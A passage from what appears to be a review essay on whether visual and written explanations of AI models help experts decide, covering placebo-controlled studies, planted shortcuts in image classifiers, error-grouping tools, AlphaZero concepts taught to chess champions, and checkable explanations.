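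The benefits study gives firmer evidence. Participants were equally satisfied with the software after placebos and actionable explanations, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. The other two ratings tended to be more favourable after actionable explanations, but Shymanski and colleagues could show neither a difference nor equality. People who made smaller errors said that practice had prepared them better (r = −0.39). But the software had shown them their error and bonus after every test answer, so they may have been rating their own results.

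Both studies used written explanations and tested what people remembered once the help was gone. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) provides a closer parallel to heatmaps in its reanalysis of Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). Without the random highlights as a placebo, researchers would have attributed all 10 points to the choice of words, which may have contributed about 3, or nothing. The random highlights may have helped just by making people agree more often with a model that outperformed them.

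A placebo may also raise confidence without raising accuracy. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested whether explanations written by a language model, shown beside scores for each input feature, helped people judge the size of a model's errors. The placebo was an explanation written for a different prediction. Accuracy was 45.0% without a written explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the placebo, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.95 with the real explanation and to 3.90 with the placebo, although the rise with the placebo fell just short of statistical significance. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from the real explanations.

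### What proxy tasks are good for

Defenders of proxy tasks can argue that they are cheaper. Buçinca and colleagues concede that realistic experiments take time and money and could slow the development of new methods. The difference was small in their own experiments, which paid each participant $2 for the proxy task and $5 for the assisted decision. The large expense is recruiting specialists and finding realistic cases whose correct answers are already known.

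Proxy tasks are also easier to score reliably. If participants have to predict the model's output, researchers can look up the right answer, which they can't always do for drug candidates.

The most practical use of a proxy task is to eliminate bad displays early. People who can't read a display when a task forces them to study it are unlikely to benefit from it when they are free to ignore it. HIVE's participants did not see the similarities that ProtoTree relied on, which is reason enough to redesign ProtoTree's patches before asking ornithologists to use them. The test works best for problems that anyone could notice, such as an ambiguous colour scale. If a layperson can't judge whether a highlighted chemical group is toxic, that is little evidence that a chemist couldn't. Passing the test is even weaker evidence that a display will help, because people must also choose to use it when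 no task requires them to.

### What the best possible decision would be

Even a study of real decisions can be hard to interpret, because a poor score may mean that participants used the display badly or that nobody could have done better with the information they had.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call decisions flawed only if they know what the best decision was. Researchers therefore have to specify the uncertain fact, the available choices, the payoff for each choice, and how the information on the screen relates to the fact. They also have to tell participants enough for a perfectly rational person to work out the best choice. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. Researchers concluded that people had decided badly in 39 of these studies,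 but in only ten of the 39 did they give participants enough information to work out the best choice in at least one condition.

The payoff matters because the best decision is often not the one that turns out right most of the time. In one of their invented examples, people decide whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Booking earns 50 cents if the flight is on time and loses a dollar if it is delayed. Declining loses 50 cents if the flight is on time and earns 80 cents if it is delayed. If q is the chance of a delay, booking is the better choice only when

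0.5(1 − q) − q > −0.5(1 − q) + 0.8q,

which means when q is below about 36%. Someone who declines a flight with a 40% chance of delay has decided correctly, even though it will probably leave on time. Discovery works the other way round. If a success is worth ten times the cost of a test, an expert should test a candidate with a 20% chance of working. An accuracy score will mark that decision as wrong four times in five.

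Guo and colleagues, who separated reliance loss from discrimination loss, make a similar objection to the usual measure of over-reliance, which treats every acceptance of a wrong output as an equal mistake. Following the model lowers average performance only a little if its answer and the person's own were about equally likely to be right, but a lot if the person's own answer was much more likely to be right.

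Missing information can also make reasonable behaviour look biased. In another version of the flight example, participants know that the model is right 80% of the time and that each mistake costs 50 cents, but not how often flights are delayed. They have to guess the delay rate, and different guesses justify different decisions. If the people who see explanations follow more of the wrong advice, the researchers might conclude that explanations cause over-reliance, even though those decisions may have been reasonable given the participants' guesses. Similarly, the participants in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* didn't know that half the model's answers were wrong.

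When participants do have the information, researchers can ask where they went wrong. A chemist may overestimate how many candidates succeed, misread the heatmap, give it too much weight, or estimate the chances well but still choose badly. Telling her the success rate could correct the first mistake, but a clearer heatmap wouldn't.

### A heatmap that adds nothing for an ideal user

Guo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to explanations. They imagine an ideal user who notices everything on the screen, knows how often each pattern occurs with each outcome, and always makes the choice with the best expected payoff. They prove that an explanation computed from the input and the model's output cannot improve her decisions if she already has both.

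In an invented example, a model screens 100 molecules and proposes the 30 that contain either fragment P or fragment Q, never both. P really does affect activity, and six of the ten molecules with it are active. Q is a shortcut, and only one of the 20 molecules with it is active. The 70 molecules the model doesn't propose are all inactive. A test costs 1 unit, and an active molecule is worth 4 units. The heatmap colours whichever fragment triggered the proposal.

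| What the ideal user sees | Her best choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individual molecules | Test none | 0 |
| The model's proposals only | Test none, because 30 tests would bring in 28 | 0 |
| The proposals and the molecules | Test the ten with fragment P | 24 − 10 = 14 |
| The proposals and the heatmap, but not the molecules | Test the ten with fragment P | 14 |
| The proposals, the molecules and the heatmap | Test the ten with fragment P | 14 |

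The heatmap contains valuable information, since it is worth 14 units to someone who can't see the molecules. But a user who can see them already knows which fragment each one contains. If x is the molecule, ŷ the model's output and z the explanation, then

Pr(active | x, ŷ, z) = Pr(active | x, ŷ).

Her estimate of the chances stays the same, so her best choice does too.

A real chemist may overlook a small fragment in a complicated drawing. Suppose that without the heatmap she tests eight molecules with P and eight with Q, finding 5.2 active molecules on average for a payoff of 4.8. With the heatmap she tests nine with P and four with Q, and her payoff is 9.4. Making the fragment easier to notice has raised her payoff by 4.6 units, about a third of the 14 that an ideal user could gain. A better display or more training might recover some of the rest.

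The benefit also depends on what the user already knows. If she has no idea which fragment matters, colouring it won't help her. Guo and colleagues make this point about users who don't know how the inputs or the predictions relate to the truth. These users need the display to show the relevant fact directly, such as the probability that the prediction is right. HIVE's participants were close to this position, because they knew little about birds and couldn't see the species names.

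Graph paths can still be useful despite the proof, because no pharmacologist can remember the millions of relations in a drug network. A path may show her a relation she has never read about. The ideal user would already know that relation, so showing it also counts as compensating for a human limit.

### Explaining a null result

This approach can show why an explanation failed. Guo and colleagues reanalysed Bansal's experiments on beer and book reviews, where explanations brought little or no improvement. They took the answers people gave without explanations and calculated how much an ideal user could improve on them by also seeing the explanations. The possible improvement was almost zero, except for one kind of explanation on the book reviews. Because the explanations had so little to add, we can learn little from these experiments about whether people can use a good one. The heatmaps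 and examples for the fake hotel reviews could have supplied between 26% and 39% of the possible improvement, and people did improve on that task.

Researchers could run this check before a full study by asking a few people to decide without explanations. They could also use it to design better explanations. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports that an explanation designed to convey information about the true outcome, not only the model's prediction, improved performance over an existing method, but that it still needs testing in real work.

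The main difficulty is calculating the ideal user's score. If every photograph or molecule in the data is unique, she gets a perfect score, as if she had memorised the answers. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases, but the benchmark then depends partly on the grouping. In discovery, researchers may also disagree about what a success is worth. They can repeat the calculation for a range of payoffs, as the paper suggests, but they cannot calculate the success rate for a kind of drug that nobody has tried.

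Defenders of simpler studies can also fairly reply that random assignment is enough to estimate whether explanations improved the chosen score. Researchers can show people predictions with or without explanations and compare the scores, without knowing what an ideal user would have done. They need that benchmark to explain the result or to claim that people decided badly. They still need a score that reflects what the decision is worth, and accuracy often doesn't.

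### Rejected candidates leave no record

Discovery produces benefits only after follow-up, but the experiments on DrugExplorer, HIVE and Bansal's reviews all ended once participants gave their answers. Later laboratory results would be a better measure, but they rarely cover the candidates that experts rejected.

Guo and colleagues illustrate this situation with a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Declining always scores the same amount between 0 and 1, because nobody then learns whether the patient had the disease. A laboratory that used this scoring would get the same score for dropping a drug whether or not the drug worked.

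The leukaemia experiment with Co-Scientist did follow experts' choices into the laboratory, but it did not compare choices made with and without an explanation.

Researchers can learn about rejected candidates if the outcome of every case is known, regardless of what anyone decided. To demonstrate the biopsy example, Guo and colleagues used hospital records and inferred heart disease from blood tests, so nobody had to order a biopsy. The decisions came from a rule applied to radiology reports, not from doctors using explanations. For drug discovery, researchers could use a collection of compounds that a laboratory has already tested on cells. They could hide the results, let experts choose with and without explanations, and count the good candidates each group missed. This would be much closer to discovery than a test on photographs of birds, although experts might recognise some of the drugs,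 and success on cells is only an early sign that a drug works.

Researchers can still compare two displays using untested candidates if both groups of experts judge the same list and the laboratory tests every candidate that either group accepts. Suppose each group accepts 20 of 100 candidates, with ten in common. The laboratory tests these 30 and finds that five of the 20 chosen without pictures work, compared with eight of the 20 chosen with them. The pictures led to three more discoveries and three fewer failures. Nobody knows how many of the other 70 would have worked, but they don't affect the difference because both groups rejected them.

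They would matter if both groups had dismissed a drug that works, but in a way no expert expects. The laboratory would have to test some of the 70 to find it. If two of the 70 work, a random sample of 20 would miss both about half the time.

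## Can explanations help people find something they were not told to look for?

Experts can easily dismiss a drug that works in a way none of them expects, because their experience gives them no reason to look for it. A visual explanation could in principle help them spot it. It could also reveal a fault nobody suspected in a model, such as relying on a hospital's label in an X-ray instead of the patient's bones. In both cases, the expert has to notice a feature, realise that it matters and work out what it is. An expert who has already been warned about the label only has to check whether the explanation highlights it.

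The three views have different implications for this question. If explanations help by matching how experts reason, they should help least with a feature that plays no part in that reasoning, although a picture that contradicts an expert's expectations might still alert her. If explanations mainly persuade, people will accept a flawed model along with its pictures. If most studies measure the wrong thing, one objection is that an experiment does not test discovery when it tells participants what to look for.

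### Planting a flaw and keeping quiet about it

In a well-known demonstration of explanations exposing a shortcut, Ribeiro and colleagues showed that a model recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo and colleagues, who pasted the hospital tag onto hand X-rays, noticed that researchers in such demonstrations usually knew or suspected the shortcut beforehand. Practitioners without that hint often struggled with the same tools. The 2022 study tested whether the missing hint was the reason.

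The researchers planted three signals: the tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blur over the background. Anyone can see the tag and the stripes, but the blur is easy to miss. Each signal appeared with only one class. The "spurious score" test described earlier then confirmed which models relied on a planted signal.

In the user study, 200 people rated dog-breed models from 1 (definitely not ready for use) to 5 (definitely ready). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the models might rely on shortcuts, but did not tell the others. Some participants saw only predictions. Others also saw a heatmap, a set of concept scores, or the training images that had most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

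| What participants saw | Sound model, not told | Flawed model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who had not been told what to look for. A rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, so these participants were unsure about the flawed model but did not reject it. Even among people who had been told, only those with concept scores rated it below the middle.

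The table also supports a more favourable reading. People who had not been told what to look for gave the flawed model a median rating of 4 when they saw only predictions and 3 with any of the three explanations, a drop the paper marks as statistically significant in each case. With heatmaps and concept scores, the median for the sound model stayed at 4, so those participants ranked the two models correctly without knowing what was wrong with one of them. A one-point difference is enough for a laboratory that has to choose between the two models, but a laboratory that uses any model nobody clearly rejects would still accept the flawed one.

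The training images lowered the median rating of both models to 3, which suggests that they made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart. In a study with only a flawed model, the lower rating would have looked like a success.

The warning had a similar effect on people with concept scores. Their median rating fell from 3 to 2 for the flawed model and from 4 to 3 for the sound one, so the gap between the models stayed at one point. The study's clearest apparent success may therefore be mostly a drop in willingness to recommend either model. For people with heatmaps, the warning changed neither median.

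But medians on a five-point scale are crude. The paper also marks the ratings of the sound model by people who had not been told about shortcuts as significant for all three explanations, even though two of those medians equal the 4 from predictions alone, so the averages must have moved in a way the medians don't show. And people who were told about shortcuts but saw only predictions rated the flawed model higher than the sound one. That may be noise, or the flawed model's predictions may have looked better on the photographs they saw. Since a one-point difference can appear in the wrong direction, those in the expected direction deserve some caution too.

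The published medians also don't separate results for the tag, the stripes and the blur. This matters because using a heatmap to find a blur would be much more like finding a subtle sign of disease than using one to find a bright tag.

### A highlighted tag can be a false alarm

Adebayo and colleagues used what they call the false-alarm measure to test whether a heatmap that highlights a tag is evidence that the model relies on it. They gave images with the tag added to a flawed model and to a sound one, which had ignored the tag according to the spurious score, and compared the two models' heatmaps. If the heatmaps look alike, a person who sees the tag highlighted has little reason to conclude that the model relies on it.

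A variant of the measure compares heatmaps from both the sound model and flawed models with an ideal picture that highlights only the tag. The flawed models' heatmaps ought to resemble that picture. The table shows the results on a standard scale of visual similarity, where 1 means that two images are identical, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 is high.

| Heatmap method | Hand X-rays, flawed model | Hand X-rays, sound model | Dog photographs, flawed model | Dog photographs, sound model |
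|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the X-rays, the flawed models' heatmaps were closer to the ideal picture than the sound models' were, as they should be. On the dog photographs, the two were almost equally close, and with plain gradients the sound model's heatmaps were slightly closer. Participants in the user study saw SmoothGrad heatmaps of dog-breed models, for which the scores were 0.76 and 0.73. Someone who had been warned about a tag and then saw it highlighted would have learned very little, which may be why the warning did not help people who had heatmaps.

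The sanity checks described earlier suggest one cause. Some heatmap methods highlight sharp edges whatever the model has learned, and a printed tag has very sharp edges. An expert who doesn't know this could discard a good model, or reject a good candidate because the heatmap seemed to show that the model had chosen it for a bad reason.

Adebayo and colleagues also simulated a person who doesn't know about the tag and has only images without it. They compared the heatmaps that flawed and sound models produced for these images. High similarity would mean that nothing looked wrong. On the hand X-rays, the similarity scores were between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for Guided Backprop. The researchers conclude that the heatmaps would not have alerted such a person to the flaw.

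By their own rule of thumb, though, 0.35 to 0.39 is weak similarity, so most of the heatmaps differed between the two kinds of model. The stronger argument for their conclusion is that only someone with both models can see the difference, and a practitioner usually has just one. She would have to look at an unfamiliar heatmap of a normal hand and realise that it ought to look different.

The heatmaps failed to show the blur even when the researchers knew it was there. On the hand X-rays, the flawed models' heatmaps had a similarity of only 0.13 to 0.21 to the correct picture. A heatmap shows where something is in an image, and viewers have to work out what about that place matters. A blurred background has no particular spot to highlight. Many real signs of disease, such as a slight change in the texture of a whole organ, could pose the same problem.

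### Some explanations need the right question first

Concept scores came closest to exposing the flawed model, but someone has to think of a concept before it can be scored. For the hand X-rays, the researchers used six concepts that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and particular finger joints, and then added the planted signals. The score for the tag showed that the model depended on it, but the researchers could not distinguish flawed models from sound ones using only the scores for the six parts of the hand.

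Concept scores are therefore a good way to test for a problem someone already suspects, but a poor way to discover one. A radiologist who suspected the tag could have confirmed her suspicion, but one who didn't would have seen normal scores. Concept scores also did not flag sound models as faulty, as heatmaps did.

Ranking the training images has a similar limitation. If a practitioner picks a test image that contains the tag, the most influential training images will tend to contain it too, and she may notice the pattern. But she has no particular reason to pick such an image unless she already suspects the tag. The influential images can also be falsely reassuring, because more of them belonged to the correct class when the model was flawed, which looks like a sign that the model has learned the right thing.

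Software can also identify concepts that nobody has named beforehand. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts images into segments and treats recurring segments as concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

An earlier experiment found somewhat better results for heatmaps. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. One model had learned to recognise backgrounds instead of animals. With two kinds of heatmap, participants gave this flawed model a median rating of 2 and a sound model a median of 4. With a third kind, the median was 3 for both. Most participants who rated the flawed model said the heatmap had not highlighted the part of the image they expected.

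A background fills much of a photograph, so a heatmap that highlights it instead of the dog is hard to overlook. Some participants still recommended the model that relied on the background. Participants rejected a model trained on wrongly labelled images much more firmly, with median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, but they said they had judged it by its predictions. Everyone in this study saw heatmaps, so we can't tell how much the heatmaps contributed to the difference in ratings between the sound model and the background model.

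These participants noticed the problem because the heatmap contradicted what they expected. A picture can reveal something unexpected this way. It works well when the person already knows that the highlighted feature can't matter, such as bamboo in deciding whether an animal is a dog.

### Describing where a model fails

A rating shows that a person is uneasy about a model, but someone has to say what is wrong before it can be fixed or learned from. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could identify what was wrong using software that sorts a model's mistakes into groups of similar images. A person doesn't need to suspect anything beforehand. She looks at a group, decides what the images have in common and describes the kind of image on which she thinks the model fails.

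The model in this study detected objects in everyday photographs of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis or broccoli. A mistake meant that the model had missed the object. The researchers planted no flaws, so participants looked for weaknesses that had arisen naturally and that nobody had listed.

Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 photographs. Two grouping tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, had produced some of the groups, and others were random selections of the model's mistakes, included for comparison. For each group, the students wrote a hypothesis, such as "the model does badly on broccoli on pizza", and marked the photographs that fitted it.

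Johnson and colleagues then checked the hypotheses, a step they say most earlier evaluations skipped. For each one, they searched the collection for new photographs that matched the description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for that object in general. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

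| Source of the groups | Correct hypotheses | Photographs that fitted the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Of all the hypotheses, 51% were correct. Domino's groups led to significantly more correct hypotheses than random groups of mistakes did. PlaneSpot's groups fell in between and did not differ significantly from the random groups. This study is the best evidence so far that a display of images can help people find a weakness they were not told about, and unlike the dog-breed ratings, it measures whether they identified the weakness correctly. But only 15 people took part and they saw only five kinds of object, so the tools might do better or worse with other images.

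Participants found the groups from both tools equally coherent, and easier to describe than random mistakes. But coherence did not predict whether a hypothesis was correct. Hypotheses were correct 60% of the time when at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted the description, compared with 61% across both tools overall.

The way the tools choose images can explain this. Suppose a collection contains 100 photographs of giraffes behind fences and the model misses 20 of them, the same rate as for giraffes in general. A tool that groups similar mistakes could show those 20 photographs together. A person would conclude that fences confuse the model, because the tool would not show the 80 photographs in which the model found the giraffe. False patterns in charts can mislead people too, but here the software has already removed the evidence against the pattern.

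Several participants asked to see more photographs, and one wanted other examples to test a description before settling on it. A few dozen new photographs would help because they can expose a false pattern with little effort. Showing correct and incorrect results together would also make people less likely to see a false pattern in the first place.

The three participants who looked at each group often disagreed about what it showed. They all gave the same explanation for only 25% of the groups from the two tools, and gave three different explanations for 30%. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could use this variety as a source of ideas. It also means that the hypothesis comes partly from the person looking at the picture. Experts might make better guesses than students, but they might also agree on the same familiar explanation.

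In discovery, it matters how much work it takes to check a hypothesis. Johnson and colleagues labelled at most 40 photographs for each one, so a tool that produces mostly wrong ideas could still be worth using. A chemist who had to run a new experiment for every pattern would find a 49% success rate respectable, but each wrong pattern would take her much more work to rule out. The researchers also couldn't check 44 hypotheses, most of which presumably described kinds of photograph that were rare in the collection. Hypotheses about unusual groups of patients or compounds would be just as hard to check in existing data.

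### Teaching chess champions what a program had learned

The strongest evidence that people can learn something new from a model comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) set out to find ideas that the chess program AlphaZero uses and people don't, then teach them to some of the best players in the world. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human games, and plays far better than any person.

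The researchers did not know what ideas they would find. They started with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, because the stronger version might have learned something there that the weaker one lacked. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with inferior lines that it had considered. Each board position along a line produces a pattern of activity inside the network, which is a list of numbers z. The researchers looked for a second list, v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

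v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ comes from the chosen line and z⁻ from an inferior one. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the idea is present. If the chosen line always scores at least as high, v may represent an idea that AlphaZero was pursuing. The researchers also allowed for plans that avoid something, by reversing the inequality.

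Most of the lists found this way are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. For the first, they took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated an idea. They trained it on some of those positions, tested it on others, and kept the idea if the training helped. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

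The other filter tested whether an idea was new to people. The researchers recorded the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, then measured how accurately they could rebuild v from each set. They kept an idea only if the rebuilt v was more accurate with AlphaZero's games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining ideas. Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would have passed both filters.

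Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles that illustrated three or four of the ideas, with four puzzles per idea. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines of play. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody named or described the ideas, so the players had to work out what connected the puzzles, much as people do with example images.

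| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Scores rose for eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster placed a bishop on its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the black king, which allows White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this idea before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

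Schut and colleagues could not say exactly what the puzzles for that idea had in common, and the grandmaster called one of the plans "not natural". Players can use an idea that nobody can put into words, but a scientist usually has to say what an idea is before she can design an experiment to test it.

### How much of the gain came from the new ideas?

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per idea, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. Across the 13 ideas, there were eight increases, three ties and two decreases, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. A standard error calculated across those ideas in the usual way can't be below about 0.32, so the gain would be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. It is still unlikely to be luck, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with a standard error of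 0.12.

A bigger problem is that no grandmaster practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines of play, and none studied its play in positions unrelated to the chosen ideas. Working through a dozen hard puzzles may itself prepare a player for the next dozen. Players could also have learned something more general, such as that the natural move is usually wrong in these puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the teaching may have primed players to look for counterintuitive moves, but argue that champions look for them anyway and are harder to prime than ordinary players. This is reasonable, but the player who improved most had solved none of the first 12 puzzles, so even a champion may have needed to learn what kind of answer the puzzles required.

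The researchers did include such a comparison for the software student. It improved much less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games than on positions that illustrated one idea. However, the student trained on one idea also got better at random positions, so some of what it learned was evidently general. The same could be true of the grandmasters.

A simple change to the design would help settle this. Each grandmaster studied a different set of ideas, so the researchers could also have tested each player on another player's puzzles. If players improved as much on ideas they had never studied, the gain would have come from practice or a change of attitude. Improvement only on the ideas they had studied would be strong evidence that they had learned them.

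*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared people who learned a strategy by themselves with people who also read explanations of it. In one analysis, readers of explanations written by experts did significantly better than people who learned alone, but readers of explanations generated by a language model did not (p = 0.75). The explanations were written, not visual, but the result shows why a self-taught group matters. Without one, improvement that came from practice could have looked like an effect of the language model's explanations.

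*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) compares lines of learners over several generations. Some lines begin with strategies from an AI, and others contain only people. Participants also write down their strategy, so the researchers can check whether people recognise the counterintuitive idea explicitly or just perform better. Either measure would have been useful in the chess study.

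People may also learn from a strong program without anyone extracting its ideas. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research by Shin and colleagues finding that Go players improved after programs surpassed people, apparently by breaking away from traditional strategies. These players could study the programs' moves. The research makes it more believable that the grandmasters learned something real, but less clear that they needed the search for concepts to do so.

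Still, the chess result is hard to explain with a strong version of the persuasion view. The grandmasters had to find moves by themselves in new positions, with no recommendation to accept, so their scores could not have risen just because they trusted AlphaZero more. The result also weakens the worry that people can learn only from explanations that match how they already reason, since several of the plans went against ordinary chess principles. However, the grandmasters were taught through puzzles, which are a familiar way to study chess, so the format of the teaching still matched their habits.

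### A new marker or another shortcut?

The chess method relies on AlphaZero being much stronger than any human player, so an idea that it uses and people don't is probably a good one. Most discovery work lacks this advantage. When a model reads scans or ranks drugs, an idea that only the model uses could be a mistake. Adebayo and colleagues mention a real model that was supposed to detect hip fractures but based its decisions partly on the type of scanner. A search for ideas that radiologists don't use would wrongly flag the scanner type as a discovery.

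This shortcut could pass both of the chess filters, which select ideas that are useful for imitating the model and unfamiliar to people. A student network could easily learn the shortcut from examples and would then agree with the original model more often. The shortcut would also look new compared with human reasoning, because radiologists don't diagnose fractures from the make of the machine.

The same ambiguity affects a radiologist who sees a heatmap highlight an unexpected part of a scan. If it highlights a printed tag, she knows that something is wrong. If it highlights a patch of tissue that textbooks don't mention, the highlight may reflect a new marker of the disease, how one hospital prepares its patients, or a quirk of the heatmap method. She can dismiss the tag based on what she already knows, but she can't judge whether an unknown marker is real that way.

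She would have to describe the feature precisely enough for other people to find it, then check whether it is still associated with the disease in scans from other hospitals and machines. Johnson and colleagues' hypotheses went through a simple version of this test. Neither the dog-breed ratings nor the chess scores required participants to make a statement that someone else could check.

None of these experiments asked specialists to find a new marker in medical images, but researchers could combine their methods in a study that does. They could plant two unfamiliar features in a set of scans, a marker that goes with the disease everywhere and a shortcut that goes with it only in the hospital that supplied the training data. Radiologists would see the model's predictions with or without visual explanations, list any features they thought worth investigating, and choose which to test on scans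 from a second hospital. Because the researchers planted both features, they would know which one deserved the test. They would have to count false suggestions as well as real ones, because explanations that doubled both would not have helped radiologists tell the marker from the shortcut.

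## Can people check an explanation, and what does checking cost?

A radiologist who sees a heatmap highlight an unfamiliar patch of tissue needs scans from other hospitals to find out whether the patch means anything. Checking is much easier when the explanation itself shows whether the model is right. Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) argue that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they allow such a check. Most explanations instead show what the model relied on. HIVE's heatmaps did this for birds, and someone who can't tell the species apart learns little from them about whether the answer is correct. Fok and Weld add that many tasks don't allow an easy check, whatever the explanation.

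If they are right, studies of explanations disagree partly because their tasks differ in how easily people can check an answer.

### Following a line through a maze

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a related idea in five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw only its answer, and others also saw an explanation, such as a highlighted path. Finding a route through a large maze takes effort, but anyone can check whether a highlighted path runs through a wall.

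The researchers proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In an invented example, the AI is wrong 20% of the time and a correct answer earns 10 cents. Catching an error is worth 10 cents, so checking is worth about 2 cents on average. Someone who values her time at $12 an hour will spend up to six seconds checking. If solving the maze takes a minute and following the line takes five seconds, she will check the answer when she has the line and accept it without checking when she doesn't. If the maze is easy enough to solve in four seconds, she will catch the error with or without the explanation.

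The results fit this account. On easy mazes, explanations made little difference to over-reliance, but on hard ones, people with explanations accepted fewer wrong answers. Over-reliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to use and how much a correct answer paid. In the last experiment, the researchers estimated how much people valued different explanations by measuring how much pay they would give up for them, and those results also fit.

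This may explain some of the null results in earlier sections. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, people could read a short beer review almost as quickly as they could study the highlighted words, so the highlights saved little time. DrugExplorer's node lists failed because they added time. Participants spent five times as long on them as on the prediction alone and were right no more often.

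It also suggests that over-reliance can change with the stakes. A chemist choosing a compound for months of work has far more at stake than someone earning a small bonus, so she should be willing to check more carefully, though this helps only if there is a check she can carry out.

### Pointing to the answer in a document

Checking an answer read off a page is almost as easy as checking a maze. The model in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* first makes a heatmap of the parts of the page relevant to a question, then draws a rectangle around the likely answer. The software crops the page to that rectangle, and the model produces its final answer from the cropped image alone. The rectangle is faithful in a strong sense, because nothing outside it can affect that last step.

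Seventeen volunteers, 11 of them students, tested the explanations. Each judged six of the model's answers, four correct and two wrong. They accepted the correct answers 88% of the time (about 60 of 68 judgments) and the wrong ones 9% of the time (about 3 of 34). For six more documents, they saw the heatmap and rectangle without the model's answer and answered the question themselves. They found the correct answer 88% of the time when the model had been right and 15% of the time when it had been wrong. Their average confidence fell from 6.4 to 3.35 on a seven-point scale, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong.

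These results are much better than HIVE's, but the study's design leaves their cause unclear. Participants could see the document throughout, and no group worked without explanations, so participants might have answered the four easier questions just as well by reading the page. The figure of 0.15 is also hard to interpret. A misplaced rectangle may have given people no false answer to accept, or it may have drawn their attention away from a correct answer elsewhere on the page. All 34 of those attempts also concerned the same two documents, which may have been difficult.

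Participants found the rectangle more useful than the heatmap. On average, they rated the rectangle 6 out of 7 for helping them verify answers and the heatmap 3.71 for matching where they would have looked. They also tended to agree that some heatmaps looked plausible but highlighted irrelevant regions. These results fit Fok and Weld's argument, since the rectangle shows the reader exactly what to check.

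This restriction makes the model less accurate. On the larger of two document collections, it answered 61% of questions correctly, compared with 80% for an ordinary model. The ordinary model also received a more detailed image, so the restriction may not account for the whole gap. Cropping itself does little harm if the rectangle is in the right place. On the smaller collection, a version that received the correct region scored 0.87 on a measure that gives partial credit, compared with 0.77 for the ordinary model and 0.43 for the version that had to find the region itself. Processing each page twice also roughly doubled the running time.

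If people judged 100 answers from the larger collection as well as the volunteers judged theirs, they would accept about 57, of which 94% would be correct, and would have to look up the other 43 themselves. Someone who accepted everything from the ordinary model would get 80 correct answers with no extra work, but wouldn't know which 20 were wrong. The checkable model is a good choice when looking up an answer takes a minute, but in drug discovery the equivalent is running an experiment.

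### When every link is true and the drug still fails

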